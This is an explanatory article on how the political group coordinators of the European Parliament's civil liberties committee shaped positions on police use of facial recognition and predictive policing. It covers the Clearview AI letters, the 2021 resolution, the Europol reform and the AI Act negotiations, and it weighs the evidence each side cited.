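# The political group coordinators on the European Parliament's civil liberties committee and AI in policing, 2019–2029

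## Who are the coordinators, and what can they decide?

The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union. Its members (MEPs) sit in political groups rather than by country. These groups include the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe. MEPs do most of their legislative work in committees, where each group may choose one of its members as coordinator, who speaks for the group and guides its position. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) handles policing, along with borders, asylum, data protection and fundamental rights. When police forces began to use artificial intelligence, LIBE's coordinators were therefore among the MEPs who had to work out their groups' positions on it. The best known are Birgit Sippel for the S&D; Sophie in 't Veld, who held the post for Renew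 in the 2019–2024 term; and Jeroen Lenaers, who held it for the EPP for most of that term.

The argument has mostly been about two uses of software. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, usually without their involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. "Real-time" identification works on live footage, as when cameras in a railway station check every passing face against a list of wanted people and a match alerts an officer while the traveller is still on the platform. "Post" identification works on recordings, as when a detective takes a still from a shop's security video the morning after a break-in and searches a police photo database for the face. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, so a brief pause does not exempt a live system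 from the stricter rules.

Predictive policing means using software to estimate who will commit a crime or where crime will occur. For example, a duty sergeant might send tonight's patrol to streets that a program has marked as likely burglary targets.

### How a file moves through LIBE

LIBE had 68 members in 2019 and has 75 now. AI in policing is a small part of their work. EUobserver's *LIBE* (2024), a guide to the committee at the start of the 2024–2029 term, puts migration well ahead of other topics and presents AI as a tool that criminals use against the police, not one that the police use.

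An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The President of the Parliament refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. The Parliament changed this step in a reform that began with a working group set up in January 2023 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform “Parliament 2024”* (European Parliament, 2024), which took effect on 16 July 2024, gives a committee or a political group two weeks to challenge the referral. The Conference of Presidents, made up of the President and the group leaders, then decides. If a subject falls to two committees about equally, they can handle the proposal jointly.

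The committee next appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and negotiate compromise amendments with the rapporteur. The committee then votes on the amendments and on the report as a whole. If the file is a proposed law, the rapporteur leads for the Parliament in trilogues, which are closed negotiations with the Commission and the Council (the national governments). The plenary, the sitting of all MEPs, may vote on the Parliament's position before those talks begin, and it must vote on the resulting text. A resolution, which has no legal force, goes straight from committee to plenary.

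### What the rules let coordinators decide

Rule 214 of the Rules of Procedure of the European Parliament (2019) gave the coordinators their formal powers in the 2019–2024 term. The committee chair convened them when necessary to prepare the committee's decisions, particularly on procedure and the appointment of rapporteurs. The committee could also delegate certain decisions to them, but not the adoption of reports, motions for resolutions, opinions or amendments. The coordinators could therefore settle who drafted a report and on what timetable, but the full committee had to adopt the text.

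Motions for resolutions were added to that list of exceptions after April 2012. *Pulling the Strings*, Kaeding and Obholzer's 2012 study of coordinators, reprints the rule as it stood that month, and the list does not include them.

Coordinators normally work by consensus. If they can't reach it, those in favour of a decision must clearly represent "a large majority" of the committee's members, with each coordinator weighted by the strength of their group. The rule sets no percentage, so what counts as a large majority is a matter of judgment. On the present committee the EPP has 20 seats, the S&D 13 and Renew 9, a total of 42 out of 75, or 56%. The EPP and the three groups to its right have 40. Either combination could win an ordinary committee vote if its members attended and voted together. It's much less clear that either could force a decision through a coordinators' meeting, so the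 groups outside it have some protection on procedural decisions that they don't have in votes on substance.

The chair announces the coordinators' decisions in committee, and they count as adopted unless somebody contests them. Most of this process takes place out of public view. Only coordinators have a right to attend their meetings as members, although the chair may invite the committee's vice-chairs as advisers. MEPs who belong to no group (LIBE currently has two) cannot name a coordinator and rely on a member of their secretariat to attend the meetings.

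The April 2024 reform amended dozens of rules but did not change the text of the rule on coordinators. The rule was renumbered, however, and in the July 2025 edition of the rules (European Parliament, 2025), coordinators come under Rule 220 and shadow rapporteurs under Rule 221.

### What they can do without a rule

A coordinator's influence inside the group probably matters more than anything in Rule 214. Coordinators can appoint shadow rapporteurs and mobilise their colleagues for important votes, according to the Parliament's explanation of the job, reported in Petitjean's *Overview of political group coordinators by committee*. EPP coordinators chair the group's members on the committee, build agreement among them, negotiate with the other groups and act as spokespeople, according to Agence Europe's *EPP Group in European Parliament elects its coordinators for parliamentary committees*.

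Kaeding and Obholzer add some less visible tasks. Coordinators share out reports among the groups, draw up the speakers' lists for plenary debates, and compile the voting instructions, which set out the group's line on each vote. MEPs vote very cohesively once their group has a line, so whoever writes the instructions can move many votes at once. But a coordinator can't simply choose the line. In a large group they have to broker it between national delegations that may disagree, and a coordinator who misjudges what colleagues will accept loses credibility with the other groups as well. The study describes coordinators' influence on votes but doesn't measure it, and its data cover only the nationality and experience of almost 250 MEPs who served as coordinators between 2004 and 2012.

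MEPs can fight over how reports are shared out. Science|Business' *Controversy erupts over how rapporteurs for FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund* describes a dispute in the industry and research committee, where MEPs from groups on the left and right complained that colleagues had ignored normal procedure and divided the rapporteur posts "behind closed doors".

Group size also affects whether coordinators negotiate laws themselves. Kaeding and Obholzer found that coordinators in large groups spend much of their time in meetings with their own side and can leave rapporteurships and shadow posts to colleagues. Small groups have too few members for that. On the trade committee in 2012, the Greens had two members and the EPP eleven, and a coordinator in the Greens' position often has to do the shadow work and attend the trilogues. This suggests that the coordinators of the EPP, the S&D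 and Renew would be largely absent from negotiations on any given law, however much they cared about it.

### The coordinators from 2019 to 2026

The Brussels news agency Agence Europe published the coordinators' names for the 2019 term in July 2019, in its *Updated list of political group coordinators in European Parliament’s parliamentary committees*. The October 2024 names below come from EUobserver.

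| Group | July 2019 | October 2024 | Changes between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Roberta Metsola (Malta); deputy Jeroen Lenaers (Netherlands) | Lena Düpont (Germany) | Lenaers succeeded Metsola in 2020; the group elected Düpont on 17 July 2024 |
| S&D (social democrats) | Birgit Sippel (Germany) | Birgit Sippel | None |
| Renew (liberals) | Sophie in 't Veld (Netherlands) | Fabienne Keller (France) | The group named Keller in July 2024 |
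| Greens/EFA | Terry Reintke (Germany) and Tineke Strik (Netherlands) | Tineke Strik and Saskia Bricmont (Belgium) | By April 2022 Strik was coordinator, with Bricmont as deputy |
| The Left (GUE/NGL in 2019) | Cornelia Ernst (Germany) | Estrella Galán Pérez (Spain) | New coordinator by October 2024 |
| ECR (conservatives) | Patryk Jaki (Poland), awaiting confirmation | Assita Kanko (Belgium) | The group named Kanko in July 2024 |
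| Far right: ID, then PfE | Annalisa Tardino (Italy), for ID | Fabrice Leggeri (France), for PfE | ID ceased to exist in 2024 |
| Far right: ESN | (no such group) | Milan Uhrik (Slovakia) | Group founded in 2024 |

Only Sippel and Strik are on both lists. The most striking newcomer is Leggeri, who used to run Frontex, the EU's border agency. He is now a group coordinator on the committee that questioned him hardest when he led the agency.

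Sippel is a German Social Democrat who has been an MEP since 2009. She became S&D coordinator in 2014. The British MEP Claude Moraes held the post in 2012, according to Kaeding and Obholzer's list. Sippel was already an experienced coordinator when police AI reached the committee, and she is the only one of the three best-known coordinators who still has the job.

Lenaers, a Dutch Christian Democrat, entered the Parliament in 2014 and spent his first term on the employment committee. He joined LIBE in 2019 as Metsola's deputy. The minutes of the European Parliament (2020) record her election as its First Vice-President on 12 November 2020, and Lenaers became coordinator that year, most likely in the same month. Agence Europe's *EPP group chooses Roberta Metsola for European Parliament presidency* describes her as the "former EPP coordinator" in November 2021, when the group chose her as its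 candidate for President of the Parliament. In September 2020 the EPP Group (2020) had already made Lenaers its coordinator on a special committee on foreign interference. VoteWatch Europe, an organisation that tracked MEPs' votes, ranked him the most politically influential Dutch MEP of 2021, according to Maastricht University's *Leading actor in the European Parliament*. In February 2024 he became a vice-chair of the EPP group and its chief whip. He still sits on LIBE, and EPP Group's *Jeroen LENAERS* lists him as vice-chair of the Intergroup on the Police, an informal group of MEPs interested in policing.

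In 't Veld belonged to LIBE and the Renew group throughout the 2019–2024 term but changed parties twice. The European Parliament's *Sophia IN 'T VELD*, her official profile, dates her departure from the Dutch liberal party D66 to June 2023. She then sat as an independent until May 2024, when she joined Volt, a small pan-European party. It is unclear whether she remained Renew's coordinator after leaving D66, because the profile lists committee seats, which she kept, but not coordinator posts. The rest of her record shows a steady interest in surveillance. She was a substitute on the special committee on artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022, and then a full member of the inquiry into Pegasus, the spyware that governments had used against journalists and politicians. She was also rapporteur on a directive that made breaches of EU sanctions a crime and shadow rapporteur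 on the ePrivacy Regulation.

Bion's *Conservatives and Liberals in European Parliament appoint their coordinators*, of 22 July 2024, lists her successor, Keller, among the Renew coordinators. Renew Europe's later list, in *There's no stopping the united pro-European family*, also includes Keller but already has a new coordinator for trade. The S&D Group's *Coordinators* page lists Sippel and gives the length of the mandate as two and a half years.

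Both women are therefore near the end of their current mandates. LIBE's chair, the Spanish EPP member Javier Zarzalejos, began a term of the same length on 23 July 2024 (Agence Europe, *Spain’s Javier Zarzalejos succeeds his compatriot Juan Fernando López Aguilar*). In the previous Parliament, LIBE held its mid-term vote on 26 January 2022 (Agence Europe, *Eight parliamentary committees and three sub-committees renew their bureaux*, 2022). Groups choose their coordinators again at about the same point, so the next selection should fall around January 2027.

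### Who negotiated the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament gave it jointly to LIBE and the internal market and consumer protection committee (IMCO). The co-rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE.

Under the joint procedure, a group with a co-rapporteur on one committee could also have a shadow on the other. The S&D's shadow was Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of LIBE, and Renew's was Svenja Hahn, a German member of IMCO. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, was among the shadows for Greens/EFA. Neither the two co-rapporteurs nor these three shadows were LIBE coordinators, but two of the shadows did coordinate for their groups on other committees. Lagodinsky was the Greens' coordinator on the legal affairs committee in the April 2022 list from Greens/EFA (2022), and Hahn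 became Renew's on IMCO in July 2024, after the law was finished.

This is roughly what one would expect from large groups, where coordinators hand files to colleagues. If their groups followed the usual practice, Sippel still helped choose Vitanov for the S&D's LIBE seat on the file, and in 't Veld helped put Tudorache forward as co-rapporteur. Vitanov was an obvious choice, since he had already drafted the Parliament's 2021 resolution on the use of AI by police and courts.

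## What did the coordinators and their groups say about police AI before the AI Act talks?

### The Clearview AI letters

In January 2020 Renew's members on LIBE took up the case of Clearview AI, an American company that had copied more than three billion pictures from social media and other websites. A police officer could upload a photograph of someone to Clearview's app and get links to other public pictures of that person. The New York Times reported on 18 January that over 600 law enforcement agencies worldwide were using it.

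Four days later, in 't Veld and seven Renew colleagues wrote to the Commission and to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. According to Renew Europe's announcement, they asked whether any police force or intelligence agency in the EU was using Clearview, and whether the company was using pictures of people in the EU. They also asked whether such use was consistent with EU privacy law and the EU's law enforcement agreements with the United States, and whether a recommendation would follow. Fabienne Keller, in 't Veld's eventual successor, was one of the eight.

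In 't Veld, speaking as coordinator, welcomed the "reflection pause" on facial recognition that the Commission was considering. But she added that "technology won't wait" and asked both bodies for urgent guidance, without calling for a ban. Moritz Körner, a German liberal on the committee, went further and said the EU must prevent police from using indiscriminate facial recognition.

The EDPB (2020) answered on 10 June, nearly five months later. It cited Articles 8 and 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the 2016 law on how police handle personal data. Under these articles, police may use biometric data to identify someone only if EU or national law provides for it, it is strictly necessary, and there are safeguards for the people concerned. Police can meet those conditions when they compare a photo with an official database that exists under such a law. The Board considered Clearview "fundamentally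 different", because police would share personal data with a private company outside the EU, which would then match it against an arbitrary mass of pictures from the web.

The Board doubted that any EU or national law gave police a legal basis for using Clearview. Even if one existed, using a database of pictures collected on a mass scale, with no precise connection to the purpose of the search, would probably fail the test of strict necessity. Uploading a suspect's photo would also transfer personal data to the US, and neither of the two main EU–US data arrangements of the time, the Privacy Shield and the Umbrella Agreement, would cover the transfer. Police would therefore have to meet the directive's separate, strict conditions for sending data to private firms abroad. The Board concluded that police use of Clearview would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime".

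The answer was fairly strong on the law but weak on the facts. The Board called its assessment preliminary. It knew from media reports that Clearview had been in contact with police in several member states, and noted that one country had publicly acknowledged limited use, but it did not list the users. Only the national authorities could investigate individual cases, and several had begun inquiries. The Board also said little about intelligence services, because national security falls only partly under EU law. It told the MEPs that the wider question of how far a democratic society should accept facial recognition "calls for political choices to be made".

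### What the October 2021 resolution asked for

LIBE was already preparing a text on those choices. On 20 February 2020 it held a hearing on AI in criminal law, with speakers from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor, a UN crime research institute and civil society, according to Identity Week's *EU to debate facial recognition in criminal law*. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, also took part. Its representative, Kleijssen, recalled its decades of work on regulating new technologies, from medicines to human cloning (*LIBE Public Hearing*, 2020). A LIBE delegation visited the United States that month, where police in New York City and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told it they had phased out predictive policing because it was ineffective and discriminatory.

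Wahl reported in the legal journal eucrim that the first draft came from an earlier rapporteur, Tudor Ciuhodaru, who stressed the great opportunities AI offered the police. Vitanov then took over the file. LIBE adopted his report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Paulic's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The plenary voted in October.

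In the adopted text, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), MEPs asked for a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except when used to identify victims of crime. This position is more cautious than many accounts of the text suggest. The moratorium would last until technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic oversight, and there was empirical evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. As written, it covered recorded images as well as live footage, so it would also have stopped a detective from searching a police database with a still from a shop's security camera.

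MEPs wanted a permanent prohibition on automated recognition of other features, such as gait, voice and fingerprints, in publicly accessible spaces. Oddly, this was stricter than their demand on faces. But they also called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data, "including facial images", that leads to mass surveillance in such spaces. They didn't define mass surveillance, so it's unclear whether the ban would cover using a few cameras to look for one wanted person. The headline of Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) is therefore somewhat stronger than what MEPs demanded. Vitanov spoke of a moratorium in a statement reprinted in PSC Europe's *Parliament votes against the use of AI for biometric surveillance*.

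On predictive policing, MEPs opposed using AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics in order to identify people likely to commit a crime. This clearly covers software that scores people, but it may not cover a program that only marks streets where burglaries are likely, because the objection is to identifying people. Part of the MEPs' reasoning is weak. They credited the American departments' turn to community policing with a fall in crime, but their only evidence was what the police had told the delegation, which can't establish what caused the fall.

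MEPs called for a ban on the use of private face databases in law enforcement, naming Clearview and repeating the EDPB's conclusion from the year before. They also wanted governments to make police disclose whether they used Clearview or a similar service, a question in 't Veld and her colleagues had asked in January 2020.

The border lie detector was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project tested in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Travellers answered an automated interview by webcam before a trip, and software analysed 38 "microgestures" for signs of deception. MEPs expressed "strong concern" about the project. They asked the Commission to stop funding biometric research likely to lead to indiscriminate mass surveillance, but did not specifically ask for a ban on lie detectors.

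Like any resolution, this one was not binding. It mattered because it came six months after the AI Act proposal, before the Parliament had settled its position on the proposal.

### The split with the EPP

Some EPP members tried to change the text in plenary. The voting record on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, lists three amendments, to the paragraphs on predictive policing, the facial recognition moratorium and mass surveillance. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* (2021) describes what they would have done:

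- Police could have used predictive policing with "the utmost caution" and with safeguards against bias.
- Better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight would have replaced the moratorium.
- The EU would have stopped funding only mass surveillance that broke EU or national law. Mass surveillance with AI would have remained possible where "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior authorisation and limits on place and time.

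European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and 39 other organisations urged MEPs to reject all three, arguing that they would enable discriminatory policing and mass surveillance. MEPs rejected them on 5 October.

In the debate the day before, Lenaers stressed the need "to look at opportunities with an open mind" (Rogal, 2021, *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*). His Belgian colleague Tom Vandenkendelaere argued the EPP's case more fully. He said that crime had moved online and that it was too easy to demand bans without considering what police officers faced. He did not want to give the police carte blanche, but he thought a strong legal framework could let them use AI safely, including facial recognition in public spaces.

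Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, was "concerned" about fundamental rights but called AI "a necessary tool" for law enforcement, according to Mangin's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. She credited digital technology with the quick arrest that July of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries. Rogal judged her closer to the EPP's caution about bans than to the resolution. Her position mattered because the Commission had written the draft law.

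Renew's speakers voted the same way but differed in tone. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, said that predictive profiling and automated decisions were as dangerous to democracy as nuclear bombs were to life. Svenja Hahn accused the EPP of pursuing "dreams for AI surveillance". Dragoș Tudorache, the future co-rapporteur on the AI Act, was more hopeful. Mangin reported that he said AI could help reduce prejudice in policing and wanted Europe to keep investing until the technology was fit to serve European values.

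The Parliament adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, and announced the result on 6 October. Rogal reported that the S&D, Renew and the Greens voted for it without exception, while all but seven of the EPP members who voted opposed it. The EPP had fewer than 200 members, so a fair number of the votes against must have come from other groups, presumably mostly conservative and far-right ones. If Sippel and in 't Veld took part, they voted in favour. Press accounts of the debate quote neither of them, and the S&D members whose arguments drew attention were Vitanov and Benifei. Lenaers is the only one of the three best-known coordinators reported to have taken part in the debate, and his contribution was brief.

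### The Europol vote two weeks later

The same committee was then finishing a law on Europol, the EU agency that supports national police forces. In December 2020 the Commission had proposed to let Europol receive data from private companies, process large datasets and develop new tools, including AI. Zarzalejos, now LIBE's chair, was the rapporteur. Parltrack lists Franco Roberti as the shadow rapporteur for the S&D and Tudorache for Renew, so again Sippel, in 't Veld and Lenaers did not negotiate the law.

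The coordinators all voted on the text, which LIBE approved by 47 votes to 16 on 12 October 2021, a week after the plenary vote on police AI. In the roll call published with the report (European Parliament, 2021), Sippel, in 't Veld and Lenaers voted in favour, along with every other member of their groups who voted and most ECR and ID members. The Greens and The Left voted against, including their coordinators Terry Reintke, Tineke Strik and Cornelia Ernst.

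The table compares the four groups whose votes on the resolution Rogal reported. The figures for the final vote on Europol come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Strengthening Europol’s mandate*.

| Group | Resolution on police AI, plenary, October 2021 | Europol text, LIBE, 12 October 2021 | Final Europol text, plenary, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | Against, with seven exceptions | 17 for, including Lenaers | 160 for, 2 against |
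| S&D | For, without exception | 11 for, including Sippel | 101 for, 20 against, 12 abstentions |
| Renew | For, without exception | 9 for, including in 't Veld | 90 for, 3 against, 1 abstention |
| Greens/EFA | For, without exception | 6 against, including Reintke and Strik | 1 for, 64 against |

The plenary backed the committee on 21 October by 538 votes to 151, with 7 abstentions. Statewatch's *European Parliament ignores fundamental rights concerns in vote on new powers* (2021) recounts that 26 organisations had sent MEPs an open letter before the vote, calling the new mandate a "complete contradiction" of the core of the resolution. EDRi's *MEPs poised to vote blank cheque for Europol using AI tools* (2021) accused LIBE's majority of "an astounding silence" about risks it had just described in its own report. In the plenary, the Green MEP Saskia Bricmont said the Parliament was authorising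 AI research for police that it had opposed two weeks earlier.

The charge applies to the S&D and Renew, which supported both the resolution and the Europol text, and therefore to their coordinators, Sippel and in 't Veld. It hardly applies to the EPP, which had opposed the resolution, or to the Greens, who opposed the Europol text.

The charge of "complete contradiction" seems too strong. The resolution accepted that AI could help police against crimes such as money laundering and online child abuse, and the Europol reform dealt with data and research, not street cameras. But MEPs had also asked for a compulsory fundamental rights assessment before police deployed any AI system, regular independent audits, and a right for defendants to see how AI had produced the evidence against them. The campaigners' letter asked for similar protections in the Europol law, particularly access for the defence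 and stronger independent oversight. The reform was the first chance for the S&D and Renew to put some of what they had voted for into binding law.

Zarzalejos rejected the charge. He argued that the Parliament had long asked for the reform, that criminals had adapted to the digital world and Europol had to do the same, and that the text added safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote to expand Europol data mandate* (2021). Tudorache defended it on similar grounds in Renew Europe's *Important steps forward in strengthening Europol's mandate* (2021), pointing to a new Fundamental Rights Officer and more resources for the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU bodies. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about oversight, but they don't explain why Europol should be free to develop kinds of tools that MEPs had just said police should not use.

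The Supervisor admonished Europol in September 2020 for collecting data on people with no link to crime, and in January 2022 ordered it to delete such data. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on Europol's new mandate on 1 February, and Bricmont objected that it would override the order, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms Europol's new tasks in processing large volumes of data*.

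MEPs gave final approval on 4 May 2022 by 480 votes to 143, with 20 abstentions. The S&D was no longer united, and almost a quarter of its members who took part voted against or abstained. The law created the rights officer and gave the Supervisor oversight of Europol's data processing. According to Computer Weekly's *Europol gears up to collect big data on European citizens*, it also made it possible for Europol to develop predictive policing models. Renew supported the law almost unanimously, though its *New deal will strengthen Europol's governance and accountability* (2022) calls for "particular vigilance" over AI and the risk of discrimination.

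## How did the Parliament come to back a full ban on live facial recognition?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already contained a limited ban on live facial recognition. Police could not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for a missing person, locate a suspect in a serious crime or prevent a terrorist threat, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The ban did not cover "post" identification, which is carried out later on recorded footage. It also applied only to law enforcement, so a local council or a shopping centre could still have run a live system. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022) criticises the exceptions and both gaps.

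The exception for serious crime could have justified live identification even for smuggling exotic plants, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023).

### How a majority formed in 2022

LIBE and IMCO debated some 3,000 amendments to the proposal on 30 June 2022, Agence Europe reported. EDRi counted 177 MEPs, from six of the seven political groups, in favour of a stronger ban on biometric identification. Only 43 MEPs took these positions themselves. EDRi reached the larger total by counting 24 of them as representatives of 158 MEPs, because some were negotiators for their groups or had tabled amendments on a group's behalf.

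Those 24 wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, whether live or after the fact. Another 18 wanted a ban without exceptions on live identification only, and one more MEP wanted to delete the exceptions. Three EPP members wanted to classify the technology as high-risk instead, which would have allowed it under certain conditions. A further 14 MEPs, including both of the EPP's shadow rapporteurs, accepted a ban in principle but wanted a looser one, so the EPP's negotiators were already arguing about the exceptions rather than the ban itself.

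By then the two co-rapporteurs had similar positions. Benifei wanted the complete ban. Tudorache, who had earlier seen a legitimate role for facial recognition in policing, now supported banning live identification by anyone, without exceptions, but not post identification. In September 2022 he told Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of Renew now supported a ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. He said Renew had considered exceptions for the police and concluded that they would be very difficult to control. With Renew joining the S&D and the Greens, supporters of the ban no longer needed the EPP.

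Sippel's objection was more fundamental than Tudorache's. On 8 November 2022 she spoke at an event in the Parliament that she co-hosted with nine other MEPs from the S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left, according to Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022). The Renew hosts were Karen Melchior and Svenja Hahn; in 't Veld was not among them. In her speech, quoted in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, Sippel called for a ban on biometric surveillance and said that even systems "without any error rates" would be unacceptable, because they would automate and normalise a culture of suspicion.

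If Sippel is right, better software can't settle whether to ban live facial recognition. Fewer misidentifications should reduce opposition based on those errors, but Sippel's objection would remain.

She also wanted to delete part of Article 83 of the proposal, which initially exempted the EU's large border and police databases from the AI Act. She named the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts; the Visa Information System; and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints. This request reflected her role as LIBE coordinator more than her role as AI negotiator, since the committee oversees the laws behind these databases. The issue received much less attention than street cameras.

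### The committee deal of May 2023

On 11 May 2023, LIBE and IMCO adopted a common text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The official roll call, in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), lists 83 names in favour.

The text prohibited live identification in publicly accessible spaces, with no exceptions. It also prohibited "post" identification, which uses recorded footage, except when police were investigating a serious crime and had a court's prior approval. The text was stricter on live facial recognition than the moratorium in the 2021 resolution, but looser on recordings.

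The deal included several other bans that affected the police:

- Predictive policing systems.
- Emotion recognition by police and border authorities, and also in workplaces and schools.
- Systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, using biometric data.
- The untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, which was Clearview's method.

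Predictive policing caused surprisingly little dispute, given that some EPP members had tried to keep it available to police in 2021. By June 2023 the Romanian EPP member Marian-Jean Marinescu was citing the ban on predictive systems as an example of the clear limits AI needed.

The EPP opposed the ban on live identification, and the committees held a separate vote on biometric identification. The ban survived by a larger margin than the rapporteurs had expected. Agence Europe gives the result as 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. According to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*, Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who sat with the Greens, gave it as 57:36:10. That would normally mean 36 votes against and 10 abstentions, which fits better with the EPP's opposition to the ban.

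Most of the EPP still voted for the text in the final committee vote, with 26 members in favour and two against. Andreas Schwab, a German member of IMCO, abstained. Sippel, in 't Veld and Lenaers voted in favour, as did the future coordinators Fabienne Keller and Lena Düpont. Cornelia Ernst, The Left's coordinator, voted against. She also wanted to ban facial recognition on recordings, and told the plenary in June that her group would not support rules that helped to perfect human rights violations at the EU's borders.

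### Did the EPP break the deal?

MEPs had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, and the EPP again proposed exceptions for live identification. The exceptions would have let police use it to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, and find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. They closely resembled the Commission's original exceptions.

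The move surprised other groups. As Agence Europe explained, the EPP had already secured the possibility of retrospective identification with a court's approval during the negotiations. In the plenary debate on 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), Vitanov complained that the amendments would make the bans meaningless. Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether it was acceptable to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. Clare Daly, an Irish member of The Left, said the EPP should be ashamed of going back on long hours of committee work.

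Schwab replied that the EPP had asked for separate votes on two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism, and had done the same in committee. He said it had been clear from the start that many MEPs, including many outside the EPP, wanted a faster response in such cases than the committee text allowed. Lenaers told The European Conservative that there was nothing wrong with proposing new clauses. The EPP maintained that the deal allowed it to do so, but other groups disputed that there was any such understanding.

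Schwab had a point, since the EPP had never hidden its opposition and the committees had voted on the question separately. But that vote doesn't show that the other groups had agreed to another in plenary. Those groups had also made a concession on recordings, and the EPP was now trying to keep it and win the exceptions too. Schwab also left out the amendment's third exception, for wanted criminals. His French colleague Geoffroy Didier described it as covering offences that carry at least three years in prison, which is potentially a much larger group than terrorists and missing children.

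The EPP had defended police use of facial recognition since at least 2021, so the 2024 elections aren't needed to explain its position, though they may have influenced the timing. EDRi pointed to press reports that the group was courting conservative voters before the elections, and Benifei accused the EPP of trying to "politicise" the issue.

### Lenaers's argument for exceptions

The Irish MEP Deirdre Clune opened the debate for the EPP and didn't mention the exceptions. Lenaers was the first EPP speaker to defend them. His argument ran roughly as follows:

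1. AI must be safe and reliable, and it must respect fundamental rights.
2. Protecting people from AI is only half of the task, because the authorities should also be able to use AI to protect people.
3. When a child goes missing, every second counts. Of the abducted children who do not survive, 76% die within three hours of disappearing.
4. The police should therefore be able to use every available instrument to prevent such deaths.
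5. The Commission's targeted exceptions were a balanced way to allow this, and the EPP's amendment followed them.

Few of his opponents would have disputed the first two steps. The figure in the third also appears in a statement by AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation that campaigns on missing children and had long argued for using AI to find them. The foundation attributes the number to "research" but names no study, so readers can't check which countries or years the cases come from, or how many there were.

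Even if the 76% figure is right, it covers only abducted children who die and doesn't show how common such cases are. AMBER Alert Europe also cites more than 250,000 reports of missing children in the EU each year, but only some of these children have been abducted, so applying the 76% to all of them would be a serious mistake.

The figure supports the claim that speed matters in the worst cases, but it doesn't show that live facial recognition would be fast enough. The three hours start when the child disappears. Someone then has to notice and call the police, who need a usable photograph and a judge's approval before they can start a search. The child also has to pass a suitable camera with their face visible. If most of the victims die within three hours, many would die before all of this happened.

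Police could save time by having cameras and software ready across a whole city, with a judge on call. This would make the exception more useful but would also require the permanent infrastructure that opponents feared. Lenaers didn't address this tension in his speech.

Live identification could still help police find an abducted child who survives the first few hours, or a child who is lost and in danger. It might save a few children even if it failed in most cases. But to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks, MEPs would have needed evidence of how often and how quickly live searches find missing people, which the 76% figure can't provide.

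Benifei argued that the committee text already let the police act "when the worst happens", since they could search recordings with a judge's approval once someone had committed a crime. That power covers a known abduction, although the police might lose valuable time by working from recordings. It less clearly covers a child who has vanished without any sign of a crime.

### False matches, evasion and cameras everywhere

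Opponents of the exceptions had several replies, and they were not equally strong.

Breyer told the plenary that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack, and that up to 99% of the suspicions it raised were false. He gave no source for the 99% in his speech, but it's plausible as a share of alerts, even for fairly accurate software. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, one of them is on the police's list, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, there will be about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one, so about 99% of the alerts will be wrong. Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023) calls this a "false alarm rate" of 99%, which could easily give the impression that the software flags almost everyone who walks past, although in this example it flags only 0.1% of them.

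Those alerts do little harm if an officer compares the two photographs and dismisses the match, but the harm can be severe if armed police stop the wrong man as a suspected terrorist. Vitanov added that the errors would affect some racial groups more than others, because the systems produced racially biased results, and that a flawed technology is flawed whether a democracy or a dictatorship uses it. This is a good argument against the systems he had in mind, but it would be weaker if the software improved.

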